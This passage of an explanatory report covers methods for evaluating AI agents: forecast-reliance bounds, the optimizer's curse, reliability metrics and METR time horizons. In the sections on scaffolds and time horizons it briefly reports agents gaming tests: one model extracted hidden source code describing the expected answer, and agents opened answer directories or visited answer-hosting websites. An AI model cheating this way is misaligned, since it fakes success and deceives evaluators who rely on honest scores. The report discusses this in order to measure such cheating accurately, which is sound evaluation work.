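| Replay with a replacement | individual failures in software or simulators | an accurately restored state, the same agent, and repeated runs with and without the change |

Reading a record takes the least effort, but it can't show what an untried action would have done, so it is best used to choose which steps to replay. Replay then identifies a step that matters, but not which part of the agent failed there. In Canale and Soulis's tests, replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged a repair score of 41.1 points, and those that redid the faulty operation directly averaged 46.5. Missing information and wrong actions both seem to have mattered, although the two averages come from different failures.

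For the refund agent, the evaluator could restore the state just before the decisive step and run the paired test there. If the agent gets the delivery date wrong, the fault may be in the predictive model or in an earlier decision not to look the date up.

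## Testing whether a decision should rely on the model's forecast

Finding the decisive step in a failed run doesn't show whether the system should have relied on its forecast at that step. The damage from a forecast error depends on the choice the system faces, so an evaluator can't answer this question by grading the predictive model and the decision rule separately and adding the grades. The faultless car in the braking example brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99%. If the forecast is 0.9% when the true probability is 1.1%, the car wrongly drives on. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 10% is an error 250 times as large, but it doesn't change the car's decision because both probabilities are above the threshold.

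Zhu and colleagues, who also divided regret into A and W, prove that however small a model's largest error is, it can reverse the order of two actions if their values are close enough. They also prove that a model can be wrong about every outcome and still value every plan correctly. For example, a model might predict everything perfectly except the colour of a light that has no effect on the task. If it always gets the colour wrong, every outcome it predicts is wrong, but its decisions are unaffected.

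When two actions are nearly tied, choosing the worse one adds little expected loss in a single decision. At a true probability of 1.1%, driving on has an expected loss of 1.1 and braking 0.99, so wrongly driving on adds about 0.11. The losses become serious when a system makes thousands of such choices with the same bias.

Measured gains aren't additive. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to identify a partly hidden object in a simulated building. One agent proposed its moves with a simple heuristic and another with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each worked alone and then with forecasts from SVD, a video generator further trained on the task's own actions.

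| Success rate | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 39.0% | 60.6% |
| Vision-language model | 50.3% | 61.0% |

The forecasts added 21.6 points for the heuristic but only 10.7 for the vision-language model, so the interaction is about −11 points.

### How far a model's errors can distort a plan's value

A plan's value is the total reward it earns on average. If J is the true value and Ĵ is the value the model predicts, Zhu and colleagues show that

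|J − Ĵ| ≤ Hε_r + H(H − 1)R_bε_p/2,

where

- H is the number of steps in the task
- ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward for any one step
- R_b is the largest reward available in one step
- ε_p is the largest error in the predicted probability of any event at the next step, whatever the situation and action.

If each predicted reward is off by at most ε_r, the reward errors over H steps add up to at most Hε_r, because each affects only its own step. An error in predicting what happens next can affect every later reward. An error at the first step can distort H − 1 rewards, an error at the second can distort H − 2, and so on, for a total of H(H − 1)/2.

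For a task with H = 10, ε_r = 0, R_b = 1 and ε_p = 0.01, the bound is 45 × 0.01 = 0.45, out of a possible total reward of 10. When the system compares two plans, the forecast may be 0.45 too high for one and 0.45 too low for the other, so the predicted difference between them can be wrong by 0.90. The bound is much larger for longer tasks, reaching 1.90 for one plan with 20 steps.

The error in the predicted value can come close to the bound. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at each of nine steps after the first, but the model predicts a 1% chance at every step that it breaks down for good. The predicted value is then too low by about 0.44, and the bound is 0.45. For the model that is wrong only about the coloured light, ε_p is 1 and the bound is useless, although every decision is sound. A large bound therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is unfit for use. It is also hard to establish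 that the bound is small, because ε_p has to cover every situation the plan might reach, and average accuracy on recordings doesn't guarantee accuracy in each of them.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Forecasts can be unbiased for every option and still mislead a planner that picks the option with the highest forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how this happens. Suppose ten options are equally good, and each estimate of their value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, so the planner overestimates its value by about 1.54 standard deviations on average.

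The planner in Gao and colleagues' experiments drew 300 candidates at a time. With that many options, the figure would be about 2.9. The real effect would be smaller because similar plans share some of their errors.

The overestimate also shrinks when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects their original figures for this effect, which had understated the problem. The table gives some of the corrected results for three options with evenly spaced true values, measured in standard deviations of the error.

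| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse does most harm when a planner compares untested plans with a familiar one. Suppose ten new plans are all worth 0 and the usual plan is known to be worth 1. With the same errors as before, at least one new plan will look better than the usual one 82% of the time, and the planner will switch to a worse plan.

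Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) explains the Bayesian remedy of moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true values of new plans vary as much as the errors do, the planner should halve the distance between each estimate and the new plans' average. This doesn't change the ranking of the new plans, but it makes the planner less likely to abandon the usual plan.

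The problem is worse for planners that search through a learned model. The more candidates a planner tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it, and models tend to be least accurate about actions that were rare in their training data. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, call this model exploitation. Zhu and colleagues cite two early responses. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues used short simulated runs, and in 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues used pessimism, which means marking down uncertain predictions.

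The value-error bound explains why short runs help. Cutting a simulation from ten steps to three reduces the multiplier on ε_p from 45 to 3. The planner then needs a separate estimate of what happens after the third step, and any error in that estimate also contributes to the total error.

### Acting only on a large enough advantage

Zhu and colleagues turn these points into a rule they call Dual-Frontier. The system has a reference action, which it would take without the forecast, and a candidate that the model favours. It takes the candidate only if

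S − B − ξ > 0.

Here S is the candidate's predicted advantage over the reference, B bounds how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ bounds the error from estimating S with a limited number of simulated runs.

In the ten-step task, B is 0.90. With 10,000 pairs of simulated runs, ξ is about 0.24 at 95% confidence, so the system should choose the candidate only if the predicted advantage, S, is above about 1.14. If S is 1.5, it chooses the candidate. If S is 0.8, it keeps the reference because the model isn't reliable enough to justify switching, so real tests of the model are worth considering. If S is 0.1, the advantage may be simulation noise, so more simulated runs should come before any real tests.

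When a system replans at every step, the bounds must hold in every situation it might reach. If they do, applying the rule at each step performs at least as well on average as the reference policy, though individual runs can do worse. If the reference policy performs poorly, the system may too.

Getting B from the value-error bound takes a lot of evidence. In a world with only 16 states and four actions, the paper's formula would require about 98,000 real trials of each state-action pair, or 6.3 million in total, to show with 95% confidence that ε_p is no more than 0.01. This is the best case, in which the model's probabilities match the trial results exactly.

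The same evidence can be used for many decisions, as long as the world doesn't change. In an experiment with eight combinations of state and action, 200 later comparisons required 664 real trials when they shared one set of evidence, and 350,400 when each comparison used its own.

For a single important decision, testing both policies in the real environment may be easier than using the model. In the ten-step task, 10,000 pairs of real runs would measure the advantage to within about 0.24, but the evaluator would have to repeat them for every new candidate. With either approach, detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many trials, so comparisons between nearly equal policies need the most trials, and they are usually the least worth settling.

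### Tests of the rule

Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on 11,520 proposed decisions in small simulated worlds. Accepting every candidate with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful use of the model in 5.10% of cases (about 590 decisions). The rule reduced this to 0.30% (about 35 decisions).

A rule that rejected everything would do no harm, so the benefit matters too. The total gain stayed positive, but the strictest version of the bound sometimes rejected every candidate when real data were scarce. In a separate test where the system kept learning while it acted, it made 44 harmful updates without the rule and 10 with it. The number fell to 4 when the system also collected its new data where the results could settle a decision.

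The researchers then tried the rule on language-model agents that call software tools. The agent's own tool call was the reference, and a revision from Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to predict the results of actions, was the candidate. The table gives average success on three benchmarks for agents built on two small language models.

| When the agent accepts the revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
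|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| When confidence is high | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| When repeated outputs agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Under Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always accepting the revision was worse than ignoring the model. For both agents, Dual-Frontier and the agreement rule did better than either of these approaches. Accepting only high-confidence revisions, however, left Qwen slightly below its score without the model. A simpler rule that accepted any revision with a positive predicted advantage already reached 84.6% for Llama, so allowing for the two kinds of error added 7 points.

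These figures need caution because some of the paper's results conflict. On the API-Bank benchmark, the confidence rule accepted 99.6% of the revisions for Llama, so it could differ from always accepting them on only 0.4% of requests. Yet the paper reports a success rate of 88.6% for the rule and 66.7% for always accepting. Unless the researchers can explain this discrepancy, the results from the simulated worlds are better evidence for the rule.

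### What calibration requires

Nobody can calculate ε_p for a language model, so in the tool-use test Zhu and colleagues estimated B from past errors. They set aside 20% of the requests, for which they knew the correct answers, and measured how far each predicted advantage was from the real one. They subtracted an uncertainty score from each error and ranked the differences from smallest to largest. For a new request, B is that request's uncertainty score plus a difference from near the top of the ranking. With 99 past requests and a tolerance of 5%, they would use the 95th smallest difference. The bound is then too small for at most 5% of new requests. With fewer than 19 past requests, the method can't give a finite bound at that tolerance.

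This guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The evaluator knows the true advantage for the past requests, or at least an upper limit on each error.
- New requests come from the same mix as the past ones.
- The uncertainty score was fitted on separate data.
- The model, the reference and the method of choosing candidates stay the same.

For the refund agent, the true advantage may be unknown because nobody sees what a customer would have done after the other decision. A product recall would change the mix of requests, which can invalidate the calibration. A change to the planner can also invalidate it, even if the model stays the same. If the planner starts choosing the best of 300 candidates instead of 30, its choices will be more overrated than those in the calibration data.

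Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to requests overall, not specifically to those the system accepts. If the bound fails for 5% of requests and the system accepts 10%, all the failures could fall among the accepted requests and make half of them harmful. The optimizer's curse makes some concentration likely, because overrated candidates are the most likely to pass. An evaluator should therefore measure harm among accepted decisions directly. On the paper's 100-point measure of reliability lost among accepted revisions, Dual-Frontier still scored 28 for Llama and 18 for Qwen, compared with 79 and 86 for always accepting.

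B is a limit on the error in the predicted advantage. A raw confidence score, or a measure of how closely predicted images match real ones, can't replace B unless someone has shown how it relates to that error.

### Accurate forecasts that agents fail to use

A perfect forecast can still bring no benefit. In January 2026, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested nine vision-language models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agents could try an action in a simulator before taking it. The simulator was a copy of the task environment, so forecast errors can't explain the results.

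With the simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick lost the most, falling from 35% to 27%. Some individual results were better, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99%. Requiring agents to simulate every action lowered success further.

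The researchers sorted the cases by cause with GPT-4o's help. Agents often repeated actions in loops, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulator's output. The study groups the causes into poor choices about what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it. In separate tests with questions about images, agents tended to simulate only their first guess, which could reinforce a mistake. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

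Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, but they may have made more calls because their tasks were harder. In the paper's procedure, simulated steps also count towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulated often had fewer real actions left. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

Dual-Frontier's error bound wouldn't have prevented these failures, since B is zero for an exact copy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a fixed procedure simulated each candidate plan, scored the results and chose the best, so the agent never had to decide when to use the model. The forecasts were imperfect but usually helped. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but an evaluator whose agent gains nothing from a good model could try having a fixed procedure, rather than the agent, decide when to simulate.

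### Measuring whether forecasts improve choices

A forecast's visual realism is a poor guide to its usefulness. *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models used in robotics, found that the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that success in the object-identification task depended more on how well the predicted images followed the agent's actions than on how realistic they looked.

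Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that produces attractive clips from text instructions, raised success from 50.3% to 58.3%. SVD has about a ninth as many parameters but reached 61.0% after the extra training on actions, which also raised Wan2.1 to 62.6%. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no such training and took only text instructions, scored highest, at 64.8%, so training on actions isn't the only way to get useful forecasts.

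Forecasts helped much less with robot arms, where the model has to predict contact between objects. The vision-language model's best success rate with forecasts was 46.5%, compared with 44.5% without them. That is four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues measured this property, which they call controllability, by comparing the predicted images with the real ones after the same actions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) defines it similarly. However, a model that ignores the action can still score well on this measure if the action makes little difference to the recorded images.

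Competent drivers brake for pedestrians, so recordings of their driving contain almost no collisions. A driving model that predicts "no collision" whatever the car does would match nearly every recording, but a planner that relied on it would never brake. An evaluator can expose this fault by changing only the action in a scene and comparing the predicted change in outcome with the change in a trusted simulator. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures the effect of actions in this way. Chu and colleagues list sensitivity to such changes among the properties that distinguish a world model from an ordinary predictor.

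Even a model that responds correctly to actions may not improve decisions. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing the decisions themselves. The model judges whether a given plan would complete a task, suggests promising actions, and combines the two abilities to find a plan. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini this way in 31 text environments, with tasks from washing clothes to forging keys. Performance depended mainly on a few critical steps and much less on the length of the task. An average over all steps would hide this, so evaluators should score the critical steps separately, much as planner-centric metrics give more weight to the perception errors that change a car's plan.

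Evaluators can also check whether the model ranks options correctly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that consistent rankings, accurate values and reliable decisions are more informative than pixel-level accuracy. *ProWorld* (2026) applied this kind of test to a model that simulates robots at work, comparing simulated and real success rates for 12 combinations of control policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models.

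A high correlation doesn't make the predicted rates themselves correct. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5 points.

A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would therefore have a predicted rate of about 19%. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the prediction would have been about 26%, although the correlation was already 0.93. The model's predictions are good evidence of which of two policies is better, but an evaluator who used the predicted success rate to set B or to check a failure limit would overestimate the worst policies.

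## Turning a capability score into a reliability claim

Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of test requests correctly on average. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every request. The other is repeatable and always succeeds on 90% of the requests but always fails on the other 10%. The two agents differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and on pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

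| | Erratic agent | Repeatable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a single task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

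The repeatable agent is easier to deploy if the requests it fails share a recognizable feature, such as a foreign currency, because the company can then send those to a person. If they don't, both agents get one new request in ten wrong. The erratic agent passes all five trial runs of any given request 59% of the time and may still get that request wrong later.

An average score gives only a range for pass^k and pass@k. If the average is a and the runs are independent, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a, and pass@k lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. To estimate the actual values, an evaluator has to run each task repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the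 fifth power instead gives 33%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran two benchmarks repeatedly on 15 language models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

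They ran each task five times. They then repeated the tasks with injected faults such as timeouts, with changed data formats, and with five paraphrases of each instruction that imitate how hurried people type. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result.

| Dimension | Main formula |
|---|---|
| Consistency | average of outcome consistency, similarity of the action sequences, and steadiness of cost and time |
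| Robustness | accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged over the three kinds of change |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation × average severity of those violations) |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Even the separate safety score can hide rare but serious harm, since an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 2% of tasks still scores 0.98.

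The predictability score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, even though neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it will fail.

The fault test is also milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. The agent would have to handle an error in only about 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a high score is weak evidence that the agent copes with unreliable tools.

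Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency was wrong. It gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five runs. Even with the corrected formula, using only five runs makes agents look somewhat too consistent on average. The erratic refund agent's true value is 0.64, but its expected score from five runs is 0.64 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1/5 ≈ 0.71. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true value is 0.

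### What improved over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Calibration improved noticeably, meaning stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. The newest models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

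Outcome consistency and discrimination barely improved. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. A well-calibrated agent can still lack this ability. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, a user learns its average success rate but not which answers are more likely to be wrong.

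Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the two are scaled. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, so even the weakest agent already scores high on reliability and has less room to improve. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. Discrimination has stagnated too, which is more convincing evidence because failing often does not raise that score.

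### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents do. Making agents more capable would solve this if they reached perfect accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing.

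The tracker's results partly support both sides. Its six most accurate agents are also its six most reliable, so capability is a fair guide to the overall reliability score. But greater capability evidently hasn't helped the most accurate agent recognize its own mistakes. Its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and ties for the lowest of all 15 agents.

For consistency alone, the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At an average accuracy of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, but at 99.9% it must be between 99.5% and 99.9%. The objection is weaker for safety, because one failure in a thousand may still be very harmful.

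The study has limits. It used only one scaffold (the software that runs the language model as an agent) for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might change the results. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether the agents had broken rules. On the tracker, the best agents comply in 98% or 99% of tasks, so if the judge wrongly flagged 1% of tasks, those errors could account for much of the recorded rule-breaking. The researchers also set the models' sampling randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

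The benchmarks are also too small to support a strict limit on failures. Even if an agent passed all 165 GAIA tasks on each of five runs, the zero-failure bound would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 55.

### Generating a good answer and choosing it

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt. In five attempts, the erratic refund agent makes at least one correct decision 99.999% of the time, but a company that picked one of the five at random would be right only 90% of the time.

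If an agent makes k attempts and submits one, its failure rate divides into two parts:

failure rate = (1 − pass@k) + (pass@k − success rate of the submitted answers).

The term 1 − pass@k is the share of tasks with no correct attempt, which are failures of generation. The remaining failures are failures of selection, because the agent produced a correct attempt but submitted an incorrect one. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, produces a correct one for 92, and submits a correct one for 78. It has 8 generation failures and 14 selection failures, so better selection could help more than better generation. If choosing at random would have given 70 correct answers, perfect selection would add 22, and the agent's selection adds 8.

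Results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, allow a rough estimate of the two parts for a real agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses six independent runs per task, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks is therefore about 33% and its pass@6 about 67%. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is about 50%, and perfect selection among six attempts would raise this to about 67%. The remaining 33% are generation failures, which selection among those attempts could not fix.

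The better an agent can judge its own work, the closer it would come to perfect selection. Princeton's tracker gives each agent a discrimination score, which is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. The scores of the 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task and makes two independent attempts. Both attempts are correct on 25% of tasks and exactly one is correct on 50%, so pass@2 is 75%. If the agent picks the correct attempt 75% of the time when only one is correct, it succeeds on 25% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5% of tasks. If it picks correctly 54% of the time, it succeeds on 52% of tasks, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

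This calculation may be too favourable because the tracker's pairs come from different tasks, and it is probably easier to tell an easy task from a hard one than a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, keeping only the most confident results was no better than keeping a random selection. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better.

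METR's latest tests also suggest that models are worse at judging work than at producing it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 still came "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

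The company can select a decision without judgement by having the refund agent decide each case five times before paying anything, then following the majority. For the erratic agent, the majority is correct 99.1% of the time. Voting doesn't help the repeatable agent, which makes the same mistake all five times. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that real agents are a mixture of the two, so an evaluator should measure the benefit of voting instead of calculating it from the average.

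A correct answer among the attempts also doesn't prove that the agent can generate good answers. On a question with four options, five random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. On short-answer tests, an evaluator should at least compare pass@k with the result of random guessing.

A selection failure also doesn't show whether the predictive model or the decision rule is at fault. An agent choosing among five possible repairs to a program has to predict what each would do and then choose the one with the best predicted result. The predictive model is at fault if the agent wrongly expects a bad repair to work, and the decision rule is at fault if the agent predicts the failure but submits the repair anyway.

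### The software around the language model

A scaffold gives a language model its instructions, tools and memory, carries out the actions the model requests, and determines when the run ends. A benchmark score therefore measures the language model and scaffold together. To measure the scaffold's effect, an evaluator keeps the language model fixed and changes the scaffold.

Two experiments from earlier sections did this. In one, adding memory and planning to an agent that already had tool use, reasoning and reflection cut its score on math problems by almost half. In the other, which used generated rule-following tasks, a short program that applied the rules to Qwen3.8-27B's own answers removed nearly all of its errors.

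Ordinary software faults can lower a score just as a weak model can. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that a missing import had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Someone who saw only the scores would have blamed the language model. The audit also found faults that could raise scores. The agent could open a directory containing the correct answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Princeton has since removed the answers from the directory and the name from the paths, and blocked the common websites.

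Scaffolds can also change which language model looks better. Suppose model A succeeds on 70% of tasks and model B on 75% in a simple scaffold, but A succeeds on 80% and B on 77% in a scaffold that runs tests on each draft. Both results are correct, and neither shows that one model is better in general. The evaluator should report all four figures, as when a predictive model interacts with a decision rule.

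Developers usually tune a scaffold to a model, which makes a completely neutral comparison difficult. METR selects a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools many engineers use, though METR lists both among the scaffolds it can choose. For a company, the practical answer is to test the exact combination of model and scaffold it plans to deploy.

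Small benchmarks cannot detect modest scaffold effects. For an agent that succeeds on about 80% of tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±6 points with 165 tasks and ±15 points with 26. Running two scaffolds on the same tasks narrows the margin for the difference between them, but a gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be due to chance.

### What a time horizon measures

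METR's best-known capability measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

METR estimates both from one curve per model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula:

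ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. Each doubling of the human time lowers the left side by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the left side is 0, and at the 80% horizon it is ln 4, or about 1.39.

METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points determine the curve, so one can calculate what it would imply for higher success rates.

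| Success rate | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 1.39 | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 99% | 4.60 | about 29 seconds | extrapolation |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | about 1.7 seconds | extrapolation |

The last two rows show how far a claim of 99.9% is from the data, and they are not believable as measurements. The formula assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so it leaves out failures unrelated to length, such as a misread instruction. It also assumes that difficulty is linear in log time, but Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in that range, so a small change in its success rate can change the horizon a lot.

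The shortest tasks give more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of METR's 82 tasks of up to four minutes, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Some failures may come from faulty tasks, but a 2% failure rate is 20 times what a 99.9% reliability claim allows. Even a perfect record on 82 tasks would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3.7%.

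METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the published ones. That may well be right, but we can't calculate today's 99.9% horizon from a growth rate alone.

### The newest horizons

The 50% estimates have grown quickly and become less precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and people often had to guess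 how long those would take.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. These should improve estimates of the 50% horizon for strong models, but they don't help with a claim of 99.9% reliability, which depends on large numbers of tasks that the model almost always completes.

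The choice of tasks also affects the figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A score that counts them as successes measures the ability to pass the test and may be a poor measure of whether the model can do the work.

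METR's original tasks are also neater than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included both models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of capabilities. A time horizon is good evidence of progress on difficult software tasks, but a company needs its own trials to find out how often an agent will fail at the company's work.

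### Claims and the evidence they need

In the table, every claim also needs a definition of failure and stated operating conditions. The numbers in the last column are examples.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording that weaker evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent can do this task." | a verified success, with the number of attempts | "One of five attempts succeeded." |
| "The agent succeeds 90% of the time." | a representative sample of tasks, with a margin of error | "It solved 90% of the tasks in this benchmark." |
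| "The agent gives the same result every time." | repeated runs of each task, reported as pass^k | "Its average was 90% with one run per task." |
| "It works however customers phrase their requests." | paraphrases based on real requests, with accuracy before and after | "It worked with the original wording." |
| "It knows when it is wrong." | higher confidence for successes than for failures, on the work it will do | "Its average confidence matches its average success rate." |
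| "It picks its best answer." | pass@k compared with the success rate of the submitted answers | "A correct answer was among its five attempts." |
| "Language model A is better than B." | both models in several scaffolds, with the same tasks and budget | "A scored higher than B in this scaffold." |
| "It can do a day's work by itself." | trials of complete jobs in the workplace, including the harm from failures | "METR predicts that it will complete half of the software tasks that take an expert eight hours." |
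| "It is 99.9% reliable." | about 3,000 independent, representative trials without a failure, for 95% confidence | "It had no failures in 300 trials, which supports a failure rate below 1%." |
| "It is safe." | a separate limit for each serious harm, with enough trials to test it | "The judge found no serious violations in these 130 runs." |

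## Diagnosing failures in deployed systems and checking the repair

A failure in use happens once, in conditions that no evaluator chose, so the diagnosis depends on what the system recorded at the time. The work has six steps:

1. Preserve the record, including the exact software version and settings, before anyone restarts or updates the system.
2. Establish what the system detected, and when.
3. Establish which actions it considered, including any that it rejected or delayed.
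4. Replay the event unchanged, then replay it with one thing changed.
5. Repair the part that the replay shows to be at fault.
6. Test the repair on new cases.

The third step separates a car that never considered braking from one that considered it and held back, which need different repairs.

The last step, checking the repair, needs three kinds of test case. The original incident should now end well, but engineers can achieve that by fitting the software to a single recording. New incidents of the same type show whether the repair generalizes. Ordinary cases in which the old behaviour was correct show whether the repair has caused new errors, such as a car braking for shadows.

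### The Uber crash in Tempe

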